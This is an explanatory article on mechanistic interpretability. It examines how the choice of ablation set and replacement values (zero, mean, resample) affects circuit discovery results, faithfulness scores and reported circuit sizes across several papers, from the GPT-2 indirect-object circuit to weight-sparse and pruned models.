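# How the choice of which components may be ablated shapes what circuit discovery finds

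## Circuits, ablation and the parts that are never switched off

Circuit discovery is a family of methods for finding the small part of a neural network that performs a given task. It belongs to mechanistic interpretability, a branch of AI research in which researchers study a network's internals to work out which algorithms it has learned. In the basic experiment, a researcher picks a narrow task, switches off most of the network and checks whether the rest can still perform the task. If it can, the parts left on are called a circuit and are a candidate explanation of how the network performs the task.

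In practice, each circuit discovery method allows only some parts of the network to be switched off. The other parts keep running whichever circuit the researcher proposes. The choice of removable parts affects both how small the circuit looks and how well it scores.

Much of the literature goes back to an example in *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022). The paper studied how GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, continues sentences that introduce two people, say Mary and John, and break off after "John gave a drink to". The right next word is "Mary", the indirect object, and the model gives it a higher probability than "John" 99.3% of the time. Wang and colleagues traced this behaviour to 26 attention heads.

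### Inside a transformer

GPT-2 small is a transformer, like most language models since. Text enters it as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The embedding turns each token into a vector (GPT-2 adds another vector for the token's position), and the result is the first value of the residual stream: a running sum, one for each token position, that every layer reads from and adds to. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, write the update at layer i as

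r(i) = r(i−1) + a(i) + m(i), with r(0) = e

where e is the embedding, a(i) the output of the layer's attention heads and m(i) the output of its MLP. The stream does no processing of its own. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, compare it to a communication channel, in which whatever a layer writes stays put unless a later layer deletes it.

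An attention head moves information from one token position to another. At each position, it computes a query vector, a key vector and a value vector from the stream. It compares the query at the current position with the keys at that position and all earlier ones. A softmax turns these comparisons into positive weights that add up to 1, called the attention pattern. The head averages the values using these weights and adds a projection of the average to the stream. GPT-2 small has 12 heads in each of its 12 layers.

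The other half of each layer, the MLP (multilayer perceptron), works on one position at a time. It projects the stream vector onto a set of neurons, applies a nonlinear function to each neuron, and projects the result back into the stream. There are typically four times as many neurons as stream dimensions.

The smaller remaining parts include biases, which are constants that a layer adds whatever the input is. Normalization happens each time a layer reads the stream and once more at the end. LayerNorm, or the simpler RMSNorm, divides the vector by a normalization scale, a number that depends on the vector itself. For RMSNorm, this scale is √(ε + the mean of the squared entries), where ε is a tiny constant. The output matrix, or unembedding, then turns the final stream vector into logits, one score for each token in the vocabulary. A softmax converts the logits into probabilities.

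Elhage and colleagues leave biases and normalization out of their equations. They point out that one can fold biases into the weights and merge layer normalization into neighbouring weights, up to a scaling that varies. This omission matters little when describing an intact model. The scaling matters more in an ablation experiment, because a vector that has lost many of its contributions will usually have a different scale.

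### Nodes, edges and circuits

To define circuits, researchers represent the model as a graph. A node is a component, usually an attention head or an MLP layer, and an edge is a connection through which one component reads another's output. Since a component reads the sum of everything written to the residual stream before it, each node has an edge to every later node. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, count 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small. A circuit is a subset of these nodes or edges that researchers claim performs the task.

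Researchers can choose how finely to draw the graph. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) used single neurons, single attention channels and individual reads from and writes to the residual stream as nodes, with every nonzero weight as an edge. This was practical because they had trained models in which, at the extreme, only about one weight in a thousand is nonzero. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) took their nodes from sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that rewrite an activation as a sum of a few directions that people find easier to interpret. They also included as a node an error term, which holds whatever the sum misses.

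In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) use "circuit" as an operational term, since what one finds depends on how one defines the graph, selects the edges and measures success. The definition of the graph also determines what a researcher can ablate. In a graph of attention heads and MLP layers, the normalization scales are neither nodes nor edges, so no search over that graph can remove them.

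### Running a circuit by itself

To ablate a component is to replace its activation during a run so that it no longer carries information about the input. Write A for the ablation set, which is all the components or connections that a method may ablate, and C for the circuit, a subset of A. On an input x, the circuit run is

M(x | do(a = ã) for every a in A that is not in C)

where M is the model, a an activation and ã its replacement. The do( ) notation comes from causal inference and means that the experimenter forces the activation to a value instead of letting the model compute it. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, write the same run with a shorter condition, every a outside C. Taken literally, that would mean ablating everything else in the model, down to the layer norms. Actual experiments stop well short of this, and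 A records where they stop.

Everything outside A is the always-on part, which runs normally whatever circuit the researcher chooses. Wang and colleagues write, "we do not intervene on MLPs, layer norms, or embedding matrices". Their ablation set consists of attention heads at particular token positions. Running their 26-head circuit therefore also runs the twelve MLP layers, the embeddings, every normalization step and the output matrix.

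The components that are never ablated are in effect part of every circuit the method can propose, even an otherwise empty one. If the MLP layers could be ablated but all twelve were included in the circuit, the activations would be identical and only the reported circuit would be larger.

Ablation commonly replaces a component's activation with one of three values: zero (zero ablation), its average over a dataset (mean ablation), or the value it takes on another input (resample ablation). The other input is often a "corrupted" prompt that differs from the original in the detail that decides the answer. Switching from one value to another can reverse the ranking of discovery methods, so *CircuitKIT* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026), a software toolkit for circuit discovery, reports several checks instead of a single score.

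That the always-on part runs normally does not mean that it does what it did before. Its weights are the same but its inputs have changed. Hanna and colleagues spell out the arithmetic for a method that ablates edges. Let z_u be the output of component u in the current run, and z′_u its output on the corrupted prompt. Let i_e be 1 if the edge e from u to v is in the circuit and 0 if it is not. Component v then receives

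Σ [ i_e · z_u + (1 − i_e) · z′_u ]

summed over all edges into v. The z_u in this formula is not what u produced in the intact model. Component u computes it afresh, from inputs that may already be partly corrupted. The same holds for an MLP layer that sits outside the ablation set: it reads a stream full of replaced vectors and may write something that it would never write in an ordinary run.

Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, call this change of surroundings context distortion, and tested whether it can lead a researcher to the wrong circuit. They took pairs of equally large circuits and ranked the two by a standard score, the closeness of the circuit's output probabilities to the model's. Then they checked on fresh prompts how often each circuit gave the intact model's answer (for one task, a correct answer). Among circuits from four discovery methods,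 on four tasks and with resample ablation, the score ranked the circuit that did worse on this check higher in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, depending on the method. In 100 persistent cases that they selected, restoring some signals from the intact model reversed the wrong ranking 96 times. However, the check on fresh prompts also used resample ablation. The experiment therefore shows that two measurements on ablated models can disagree, and it is weaker evidence about which circuit is closer to what the intact model does.

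### Faithfulness and completeness

Faithfulness is how closely the circuit reproduces the full model's behaviour when the rest of the ablation set is ablated. Behaviour is often measured by the logit difference, which is the logit of the right answer minus the logit of a particular wrong one. Wang and colleagues average this difference over many sentences to get F(M) for the full model and F(C) for the circuit, and require |F(M) − F(C)| to be small. They measured F(M) = 3.56 and a gap of 0.46, so the circuit kept 87% of the logit difference.

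A faithful circuit can still omit part of the mechanism a model uses. Wang and colleagues give the example of a model with two identical sub-circuits in parallel, either of which suffices for the task. One of them alone is perfectly faithful, yet the model uses both. A further criterion, completeness, therefore requires the circuit to contain everything the model uses for the task. Researchers test completeness by ablating the circuit itself. In Wang and colleagues' version, the experimenter removes a subset K of the circuit from both the circuit and the full model. The two should then perform about equally well, so |F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)| should be small for every K.

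There are too many subsets to try all of them. Random subsets and whole classes of heads with the same function gave small gaps. A greedy search for bad cases found gaps of up to 3.09, nearly as large as the full model's logit difference, so the circuit fails the hardest form of the test. Marks and colleagues, and later Arora and colleagues, use a simpler version in which K is the whole circuit. They ablate the circuit, leave the rest of the model intact and measure how much performance remains.

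### The empty circuit

In the example of the two parallel sub-circuits, removing K leaves an empty circuit, which Wang and colleagues take to have "trivial performance". For a real model with a narrow ablation set, this is an assumption, but it is easy to check. The empty circuit is the model with the whole ablation set ablated. Only the always-on part still responds to the input, so the empty circuit achieves its score without any of the components under study.

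Marks and colleagues make the empty circuit the zero point of their scale. With m for the average of the metric and ∅ for the empty circuit,

normalized faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅)).

A circuit that does as well as the full model scores 1, and one that does only as well as the empty circuit scores 0. To measure completeness, one replaces C with the circuit's complement, and the ideal value is 0. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) adopted the same formula for faithfulness in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, noting that researchers often define the term ad hoc.

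Suppose a model has a logit difference of 4.0, a circuit reaches 3.6, and an empty circuit reaches 3.0. The raw ratio is 3.6 / 4.0, or 90%. The normalized score is (3.6 − 3.0) / (4.0 − 3.0), or 60%. The always-on part alone accounts for three quarters of the full model's logit difference, and the circuit closes 60% of the remaining gap.

Normalization changes the completeness test in the same way. Suppose that ablating this circuit and keeping everything else leaves a logit difference of 3.2. Without normalization, 80% of the performance survives, which seems to refute the claim that the circuit is complete. With normalization, (3.2 − 3.0) / 1.0, or 20%, survives.

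Normalizing does not always lower the faithfulness score. If the empty circuit scored 0, the normalized and unnormalized scores would both be 90%. If it scored −1.0, which is possible when the replacement values come from prompts with the opposite answer, the normalized score would be 4.6 / 5.0 = 92%. Scores can also exceed 1. Wang and colleagues found heads that make the correct name less likely, and a circuit without such heads may score higher than the full model. That does not make the circuit more faithful, so one of the two summary measures in Mueller and colleagues' benchmark counts distance from 1 in either direction. The formula becomes unstable when the empty circuit scores almost as high as the full model, because the denominator is then close to zero. In that case, the ablation set holds very little that the task needs.

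The symbol ∅ also stands for different things in different papers because their ablation sets differ, so a score of 60% in one is not on the same scale as 60% in another. In *MIB* it is the model with all components ablated. In *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition* (2024) it is the model with all attention heads ablated, so anything the MLP layers can do without heads counts as zero. Hanna and colleagues cut every edge, including those from the input, so the run is identical to the full model's run on the corrupted prompt. *MechRL* (2026) also cuts every edge, but measures how far the output probabilities diverge from the full model's and scales the result so that the empty circuit gets 0 and a perfect match gets 1. Marks and colleagues use mean ablation and describe their zero point as the model's "prior" performance, when it has information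 about the task but not about the particular input. They also measure faithfulness only from layer 2 onwards because, they argue, components in the early layers tend to handle specific tokens, which differ between the prompts used for discovery and for testing.

Even on a single scale, a normalized score only partly shows how much a small circuit's performance depends on components that could not be ablated. The empty circuit's score measures what those components do alone, but not what they do together with the circuit. For example, an always-on MLP layer might turn a weak signal from three heads into the right answer, but produce nothing useful without those heads. The empty circuit would then score zero, and all of the performance would be attributed to the heads. The LessWrong post *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* reports a similar effect from the last normalization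 step in new weight-sparse models trained to replicate the work of Gao and colleagues. That step scales up the weak signal left in a heavily pruned model. When the scales were frozen at their original values, circuits had to be much larger to reach the same loss.

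## How circuit size is counted and what the count leaves out

Papers on circuit discovery usually give a circuit's size relative to the parts that the method could have removed. Readers can easily mistake that figure for a share of the whole model. To keep the two apart, let s( ) stand for size in some unit, such as nodes or weights, and let R be the always-on part. Then

selected share = s(C) / s(A)

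running share = (s(C) + s(R)) / (s(A) + s(R))

The selected share is the fraction of the ablation set that the search keeps. The running share is the fraction of the whole model that still operates while the circuit performs the task. Even an empty circuit has a running share of s(R) / (s(A) + s(R)), so no search can find a circuit with a lower one.

For the 26-head circuit in GPT-2 small, the selected share is much smaller than the running share. The model has 144 heads, so the selected share is 18%, counting each head once. But all 144 heads together hold only 28 million of the model's roughly 124 million weights. The MLP layers, embeddings and other parts that always ran hold about 96 million. Adding the 5 million weights in the circuit's 26 heads gives a running share of 81%.

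The running share needs a unit such as weights, because the always-on part contains no nodes to count. Weights are an imperfect unit, since a normalization step has almost none yet rescales everything that passes through it, while an MLP layer with millions of weights may contribute nothing to a given task. A high running share therefore means that an experiment left much of the model untested. Finding out what the untested part can do by itself still requires running the empty circuit.

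### Weight-sparse transformers

Gao and colleagues trained their weight-sparse transformers on Python code, keeping only the largest entries of every weight matrix after each training step. They then wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two next tokens, and looked for the smallest circuit that reached a target loss on each. One task is to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it.

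The search works by pruning. It attaches a mask, an on/off switch, to individual numbers inside the model, in four kinds of places:

- immediately after each RMSNorm, where an attention or MLP block reads the residual stream
- after the activation function of each MLP neuron
- after the computation of each head's queries, keys and values
- at the end of each block, just before its output joins the residual stream

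Each masked number is a node. Switching a node off replaces its value with its average over the training data (mean ablation), at every token position in every prompt. Gradient descent adjusts the masks to minimize the task loss plus a penalty on the number of nodes that stay on. In a typical model from the paper, with 8 layers and 2,048 residual channels, the reads and writes alone amount to 65,536 nodes, so a circuit of a dozen nodes would contain less than 0.02% of the model's nodes.

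If each nonzero weight counts as an edge, an MLP neuron that reads from one channel and writes to one channel counts as 3 nodes and 2 edges. The search removes nodes, but the paper's main measure of circuit size is the geometric mean of the edge counts across tasks. By this measure, at any given task loss, circuits in a sparse model were roughly one-sixteenth the size of circuits in a dense model with the same pretraining loss.

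Both models leave the same kinds of parts unmasked, so the always-on part affects this ratio less than it would affect an absolute size. Counting edges is a bigger problem, because the edge count can fall a long way without any fall in the number of nodes. In a dense model, 100 nodes that read from 100 others have 10,000 edges, but they have only about 100 if 1% of the weights are nonzero. This probably doesn't fully explain the smaller circuits in sparse models, since the replication in *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* counted nodes and still found smaller circuits in the sparse models on two of three tasks.

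The best-known single result is the circuit for closing strings, with 12 nodes and 9 edges. It works in two steps:

1. Two neurons in the first MLP layer read the embedding of the opening quotation mark. One is positive for either kind of mark and so detects that a string has begun. The other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. An attention head in a later layer uses the detector as its key and the classifier as its value. The last token has a constant positive query, so the head attends to the opening mark and copies its type, which raises the logit of the matching closing mark.

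Gao and colleagues write that their diagram of this circuit omits "no detail". They also report that the circuit's two neurons and two attention channels have 41 edges to the rest of the network, of which the circuit uses 9. So all nine edges are weights of MLP or attention layers. The count includes no entries of the embedding or output matrices, although the circuit starts from the embeddings of two particular tokens and ends in the logits of two others.

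The published circuit sizes also depend partly on manual work. The researchers spent about a day on each of three circuits, partly to remove unnecessary nodes that the search had left in. Their circuit for counting nested brackets has 7 nodes and 4 edges in its simplified drawing. They rescaled two activations by hand so that they could drop 11 attention channels and 48 MLP neurons from it. The dropped parts have 1,217 edges to the rest of the network, while the channels they kept have 283. They checked that one of the dropped parts was redundant by replacing a later attention layer's contribution to one channel with a linear function of an earlier layer's contribution. This raised the pretraining loss by 0.0007 nats per token, compared with 0.004 when they set the later layer's contribution to zero.

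The embeddings, normalization scales, attention softmax and output matrix have no masks and run as usual. So does a dense table that adds a score for every possible pair of successive tokens directly to the logits. Masks apply to what blocks read from and write to the residual stream, but not to what the stream carries. Biases have no masks of their own. A kept node keeps its bias, which does not count as an edge.

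After the search, Gao and colleagues also fitted a scale and a shift to each pruned model's final logits, because they found that pruned models were often badly calibrated. They say it is "unclear whether this is principled to do in general". Suppose a pruned model prefers the correct one of two tokens by a logit difference of 1. Its loss is ln(1 + e⁻¹), or 0.31, which misses the paper's usual target of 0.15. Doubling the logits raises the difference to 2 and lowers the loss to 0.13, so the circuit meets the target with no extra nodes. A shift that differs between tokens can also change which token the model prefers, which the scale cannot do.

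The count is unusually thorough in other respects. Training made all weights and biases sparse, including the token embeddings, so each unmasked matrix except the table of token pairs has few nonzero entries. Adding the embedding entries that the string-closing circuit relies on would probably not increase its edge count much. Gao and colleagues also tested completeness by ablating only the circuit's nodes, and performance became much worse. If the unmasked parts could do these tasks without the circuit, performance should have stayed about the same.

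### Subcomponents of weight matrices

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, treat pieces of the weights as the removable parts. They trained a four-layer language model with about 67 million parameters and took 24 of its weight matrices, namely four attention matrices and two MLP matrices from each layer. They approximated each matrix W as a sum of simple matrices,

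W ≈ Σ u_c v_cᵀ

where u_c and v_c are vectors. Each term is a subcomponent, which measures how far the input points in the direction v_c and writes that amount in the direction u_c. A matrix may have more subcomponents than it has rows or columns.

A separate neural network estimates how important each subcomponent is at each token position, from 0 to 1. A value of 0 means that ablating the subcomponent, fully or partly, should not change the output. Training enforces this with ablations chosen both at random and adversarially. A subcomponent counts as used when its importance is above 0.

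The 24 matrices have 38,912 subcomponents, of which 9,972 are alive, meaning that their average importance exceeds one in a million. The model uses an average of 205 live subcomponents per position, or 2.1% of those alive. Dividing by all 38,912 instead would give 0.5%, making usage look sparser. The share of live subcomponents used is 1.2% in the first layer and 2.6% in the last.

The figure of 205 subcomponents is an average over positions, and the set changes from one position to the next, whereas the 12 nodes for closing strings are one fixed set for every prompt in the task. A circuit for a whole task would have to include every subcomponent used at any position in any prompt, which could be many more than 205. The count also leaves out the network that selects the set for each position.

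The decomposition omits the embedding and output matrices. In this model they are tied, meaning a single matrix serves both purposes. It has 50,277 rows, one for each token in the vocabulary, and 768 columns, for a total of 38.6 million parameters. The 24 decomposed matrices hold 28.3 million, so more than half of the model's parameters are outside the ablation set.

With these dimensions, a subcomponent of an attention matrix has 2 × 768 = 1,536 numbers, and one of an MLP matrix has 768 + 3,072 = 3,840. The 205 subcomponents therefore have between 0.3 and 0.8 million numbers in total, which is 1.1% to 2.8% of the size of the decomposed matrices. With the tied matrix added, the running share is between 58% and 59%, compared with 57.7% for an empty circuit.

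Bushnaq and colleagues evaluate predictions over the whole vocabulary, so the model multiplies its final vector by all 38.6 million entries of the tied matrix at every position. A narrower task can use much less of the matrix. Each input token uses a single row of 768 numbers, and comparing the logits of two tokens takes only two rows at the output. Counting the whole matrix would overstate its role in such a task.

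The 2.1% figure also describes a model that is noticeably weaker than the one being explained. The original model has a validation loss of 2.71. With all subcomponents switched on, the decomposed model reaches 2.72, so the decomposition itself raises the loss only slightly. With only the used ones on, the loss is 2.94. Bushnaq and colleagues report that the original model had already reached that loss after 11.8% of its pretraining compute.

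Bushnaq and colleagues also compared their method with transcoders, auxiliary networks that approximate an MLP layer using few active units at a time. Because the choice of unit could affect the result, they measured size in three ways: active units per module, active units needed to reconstruct an MLP layer's output, and active parameters. Their method lost less performance at a given size on all three counts when each method was trained with its standard objective. It no longer had a clear lead when they trained and evaluated the methods on a range of matched objectives. In the main comparison they replaced only the four MLP layers, so every model still ran the original attention layers.

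### Neurons in a large language model

Arora and colleagues worked with Llama 3.1 8B. The nodes in their main experiments are single MLP neurons, and the same neuron at two token positions counts as two nodes. To test a circuit, they mean-ablated every neuron outside it, so all the attention heads, embeddings, normalization steps and the output matrix are always on.

How much it matters that the count leaves out attention heads depends on the sentence. The tasks test whether the model chooses a verb that agrees with its subject. After "The parents", the subject is the last word, so in principle the MLP layers could choose the verb at that position without attention heads. After "The secretaries near the cars", the model has to choose between "has" and "have" at "cars", three words after the subject. Only attention heads can carry information about the subject to that position, so every neuron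 circuit for this sentence depends on uncounted heads.

Arora and colleagues also freeze some operations, but only while ranking the neurons. They estimate each neuron's importance from gradients, treating the normalization scales, the attention patterns and part of each neuron's activation function as constants, so the ranking doesn't count a neuron's effect on where later heads attend. They test the resulting circuit in the original model, where all of these respond to the ablation.

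With this ranking, about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness, averaged over four agreement tasks. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers of 14,336 neurons, so 200 is 0.04% of the neurons at a single position and a still smaller share of the whole graph. The running share is much larger because the MLP layers hold only about 5.6 of the model's 8.0 billion weights. The other 2.4 billion stay on in every experiment, so even an empty circuit has a running share of 30%.

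Both scores assign zero to the empty circuit, so they exclude what the heads do alone but still include what the heads do together with the 200 neurons.

The choice of nodes also affects comparisons within the paper. Arora and colleagues found that circuits of neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits made from the individual entries of the MLP layers' outputs. This comparison is fair in that both kinds of circuit have the same always-on part and the same empty circuit. An MLP output is a linear function of the neurons, so setting all neurons to their averages also sets the output to its average. Ablating attention outputs or residual stream entries, which the paper also uses as nodes, switches off a different part of the model, so equal node counts mean less.

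The circuits look much larger when counted in edges rather than neurons. Arora and colleagues first restricted the graph to the 1,000 highest-ranked neurons, to keep the calculation manageable, and then ranked the connections among them. They needed about 100,000 edges, which they put at 10% of the candidates, to exceed 80% faithfulness. The same paper therefore supports a circuit size of a few hundred neurons or about 100,000 edges.

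A case study gives a still smaller count of 23 neurons. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the instruction-tuned version of the model has to get from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. After the researchers excluded 12 neurons by hand from all such circuits, the automatic method found 257 with high scores. The researchers then chose 23 whose descriptions seemed especially meaningful and sorted them into six groups. Amplifying or suppressing a group changed the model's top answer for five of the six. This is evidence that these neurons influence the answer, but it does not test whether the 23 suffice, which would require ablating all the others.

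### Whether sparser weights mean simpler circuits

The post *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity* argues that weight sparsity "naturally implies circuit sparsity" if one treats neurons and residual channels as the features. If this also held for models made sparse after training, researchers could get simple circuits by removing weights from a finished model, which takes far less compute than training a sparse one.

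In *Sparse but Not Simpler*, Zhang (2026) tested this on vision transformers that classify images. The main experiments used DeiT-III, a model trained on the ImageNet collection of labelled photographs. Zhang removed 70% or 90% of its weights, then retrained the rest for two epochs to recover accuracy. For each of 100 classes, such as the American alligator, Zhang looked for the smallest set of nodes that reproduced the model's own decisions about whether an image belonged to that class.

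The graph has 74,160 nodes, at eight places in each of 12 layers. Most nodes are single numbers, but an attention head's query, key and value vectors are each one node. Zhang used mean ablation and prevented the normalization steps from amplifying what was left. Zhang compared circuits of different models only after trimming each circuit to the same level of agreement with its own model, since a circuit can always be made smaller by letting it be less faithful.

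The sparse models' circuits had about a third as many weights as the dense model's at 70% sparsity and a ninth as many at 90%, but they had slightly more nodes. They contained 15.6% to 15.9% of the nodes on average in the four main sparse models, compared with 15.0% in the dense model. Their share of the surviving weights also did not fall. It was about 24% to 25% in the sparse models retrained on labels and 22.8% in the dense model. The circuits had fewer weights because weights were removed throughout the model, not because the decisions became simpler.

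Zhang repeated the comparison with other penalties, other levels of agreement and a second model. No variant showed a statistically clear reduction in nodes, and some showed no clear difference in either direction. With resample ablation, for instance, circuits in one of the 90%-sparse models were about as large as those in the dense model.

The absolute sizes are less reliable than the comparison. When Zhang repeated the search on the dense model with twice the penalty on size, the new circuits for 18 of 20 classes agreed with the model as well as the original ones did and used 7.3 percentage points fewer nodes. A figure like 15% therefore depends on how strongly the search penalizes size, and a better search might roughly halve it.

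These results are compatible with the 16-fold reduction that Gao and colleagues found. Their models were sparse during training, so the computation could form around the few available connections. Zhang suggests that this may explain the difference and proposes testing it by training the same vision model with sparse weights from the start. Until someone does, fewer weights in a circuit are poor evidence of a simpler computation, at least in models pruned after training.

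The table lists what each method could remove and what kept running.

| Method | Ablation set | Always-on part | Headline number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Single reads from and writes to the residual stream, MLP neurons, and query, key and value channels | Embeddings, biases of kept nodes, normalization, attention softmax, output matrix, table of token pairs | About 16 times fewer edges than in a dense model; 12 nodes and 9 edges for closing strings |
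| Bushnaq and colleagues | Subcomponents of 24 attention and MLP matrices | Tied embedding and output matrix (38.6 of about 67 million parameters), normalization, attention softmax | 205 of 9,972 live subcomponents per position (2.1%) |
| Arora and colleagues | MLP neurons at each token position | All attention heads, embeddings, normalization, output matrix | About 200 neurons for subject-verb agreement |
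| Zhang | 74,160 nodes at eight places in each layer | Image embeddings, normalization with limited amplification, attention softmax, final classifier | 15.0% of nodes in the dense model, 15.6% to 15.9% in the main sparse models |

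## Zero, mean and resampled values: what each one removes

The ablation set determines which activations a researcher may replace, and the researcher must also choose the replacement values. Zeros, averages and values from other prompts remove different information, so a circuit can pass a test with one kind of replacement and fail it with another.

### What stays behind

Suppose a component writes a single number to the residual stream, and researchers study it on sentences like the one about Mary and John, where the next word is always one of two names. The component writes 5 on every prompt, which makes names in general more likely, then adds 1 if the right name came first in the sentence or subtracts 1 if it came second. Its output is therefore 6 or 4, equally often.

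Zero ablation sets the output to 0, which removes both the signal that a name comes next and the signal for which name. Mean ablation over these prompts sets it to 5, which keeps the first signal and removes the second. Resample ablation sets it to 6 or 4, depending on the other prompt. Both values still include the 5 that signals a name, but half the time the value signals the wrong one.

More generally, let μ be the component's average output over a reference dataset. Its output on a prompt x is

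a(x) = μ + (a(x) − μ)

A component's activation on a prompt x is the sum of its mean over a set of prompts, μ, and its deviation from that mean, a(x) − μ. Zero ablation removes both terms. Mean ablation removes only the deviation, and resample ablation replaces it with a(x′) − μ, the deviation on another prompt x′. In both of these cases μ remains and acts like an extra bias term.

Researchers often want to keep what all the prompts have in common because, as Miller and colleagues point out, this lets them study a narrow task without also having to explain how the model handles ordinary grammar. Zero ablation has no such justification, since zero is an arbitrary value that a component may never produce in normal use.

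What counts as constant depends on the reference dataset. Suppose the component in the example writes 0 on all other text, and sentences about two people make up 1% of general text. Its mean over general text is then 0.05, and mean ablation removes nearly as much as zero ablation does. "Mean ablation" is therefore an incomplete description without naming the dataset. Wang and colleagues averaged over prompts in which three unrelated names replaced the original ones, separately for each token position. Those averages still encode the sentence template and the fact that a name comes next. Gao and colleagues averaged over their whole pretraining dataset of Python code, so their averages contain little that is specific to any one task.

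Resampling raises the same question about where the other prompt comes from. In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson (2024) distinguish between drawing the other prompt at random from the dataset and using a corrupted version of the original prompt, which they call counterfactual ablation. Counterfactual ablation leaves in place everything the two prompts share, even if it varies across the dataset. Li and Janson class it as only a partial ablation, because the replacement still depends on the original prompt and may contain useful information about it. Adding random noise to an activation is partial for the same reason.

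### Six choices and the indirect-object circuit

Miller and colleagues compared a wide range of these options, and the replacement value is one of six choices that in their account define an ablation experiment:

- how finely the graph divides the model, from whole layers down to single neurons
- whether to ablate nodes, edges or entire paths from input to output
- which value to put in place of the original
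- whether to ablate at every token position or only at some
- whether to start from the original prompt and remove its information, or start from a corrupted prompt and restore it
- whether to apply the change to the circuit or to everything else in the ablation set

They tabulated these choices for seven earlier papers and found that no two papers had made the same six.

The last two choices differ in where information about the original prompt can travel. In the first, a researcher runs the model on the original prompt, ablates everything outside the circuit, and checks whether performance survives. This confines information about the original prompt to the circuit, apart from whatever the always-on part carries. In the second, the researcher runs the model on the corrupted prompt, restores the circuit's original activations, and checks whether performance returns. The restored signal can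 then leave the circuit and travel through the rest of the model.

Miller and colleagues then retested the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small. Its original score of 87% came from ablating nodes at particular token positions, with means computed from about seven prompts per sentence template. For the retest, they computed means over 100 prompts and changed one choice at a time. Ablating edges instead of nodes raised the score substantially. Replacing means with resampled values lowered it, although the difference was statistically clear only for nodes. The score also fell when they ablated at every position instead of only those the circuit's definition calls for.

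Wang and colleagues described their circuit as a set of edges at particular positions, so ablating edges at those positions fits their hypothesis best. The median score for that version was well over 100%, meaning that the circuit favored the right name by a wider margin than the full model did. Other combinations gave scores below 0%, meaning that the circuit scored the wrong name higher. Miller and colleagues argue that either result would have made the original researchers less confident and might have led them to a different circuit.

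The score also rose steadily with the number of prompts used to compute the means, which fits with the lower scores under resampling. Mean ablation with a single reference prompt is resample ablation, because the average over one prompt is that prompt's activation. As the number of prompts grows, the names in them cancel out and the replacement favours no particular answer. A mean over seven prompts lies between these two cases.

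The summary score also depended on the order of averaging and dividing. Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences over all prompts, then divided the circuit's average by the full model's. Calculating the ratio for each prompt and then averaging the ratios gave much higher numbers. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.1, and the circuit's are 3 and 1. The ratio of the averages is 2 / 2.05, or 98%. The individual ratios are 75% and 1,000%, and their average is 538%.

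Scores on single prompts varied widely in the real experiment too. A few outliers reached tens of thousands of percent, and scores for the middle half of the prompts could span up to 50 percentage points. The circuit therefore matches the model on average but not on many individual prompts. Miller and colleagues recommend reporting the worst cases alongside the average, since overshoots on some prompts could cancel undershoots on others and produce a good average.

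### Two more circuits

A four-layer attention-only model can complete the list of parameters in a Python docstring, the comment that describes a function. Earlier researchers had tested a circuit for this task by resampling nodes. When Miller and colleagues ablated edges instead, the circuit performed much better with mean values as replacements than with resampled ones. Restricting the circuit to the token positions in its definition lowered its scores, although the same restriction had raised the scores of the indirect-object circuit. Miller and colleagues take this as a sign that the docstring circuit performs substantial computation at positions its definition leaves out.

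The largest effect came from a circuit in Pythia 2.8B, an open language model, for recalling which sport a famous athlete plays. The prompt gives one worked example and then a name such as Phil Simms, and the model must choose between football, baseball and basketball. When Miller and colleagues ablated the whole graph, accuracy was about 33% with mean values, the rate expected from guessing, and 0% with resampled values. The circuit's own accuracy was far above zero with mean ablation but 0% with resampling.

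The score was 0% because the corrupted prompt always named an athlete from a different sport, so the resampled activations always carried evidence for a wrong answer. If the other athlete had been drawn at random, with the three sports equally common, a third of the replacements would have favoured the right sport, and the empty circuit would probably have scored near 33% again. The 0% therefore shows that the circuit cannot outweigh a specific wrong signal from the rest of the model, not that it carries no information about the sport. Miller and colleagues add that the circuit's discoverers wanted to locate where the model recalls the fact, not to find everything it needs for the task, so the result does not contradict them.

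### A model whose right answer is known

Nobody knows the true circuit in a trained model, so it is hard to say which replacement value gives the wrong result. Miller and colleagues therefore used Tracr, which compiles a short program into the weights of a tiny transformer. One such program, X-Proportion, outputs at each position the fraction of tokens so far that are the letter x. For the input y, x, z, x, w, the correct outputs are 0, 0.5, 0.333, 0.5 and 0.4.

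The compiled model has two layers but uses only the first MLP layer and the second attention head. It computes the answer as follows:

1. The MLP layer reads the input and marks each token with 1 if it is an x and 0 if it is not.
2. The attention head averages these marks over the current position and all earlier ones. To know which positions are earlier, it reads the position of each token directly from the input.
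3. The average is the output.

The edge from the input to the attention head carries both the tokens and their positions, but the head uses only the positions. With zero ablation, this edge belongs to the circuit, because cutting it leaves the head unable to distinguish earlier tokens from later ones. Resample ablation leaves the edge out of the circuit, because the third token of any other input is also in third position and the replacement therefore supplies the position information that the ablation was supposed to remove.

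A mean computed separately for each position would also preserve the information about position, so the edge would again drop out of the circuit. If the mean were taken over all positions instead, that information would be lost and the edge would return. Two experiments can therefore both use mean ablation and get different results for whether this edge matters.

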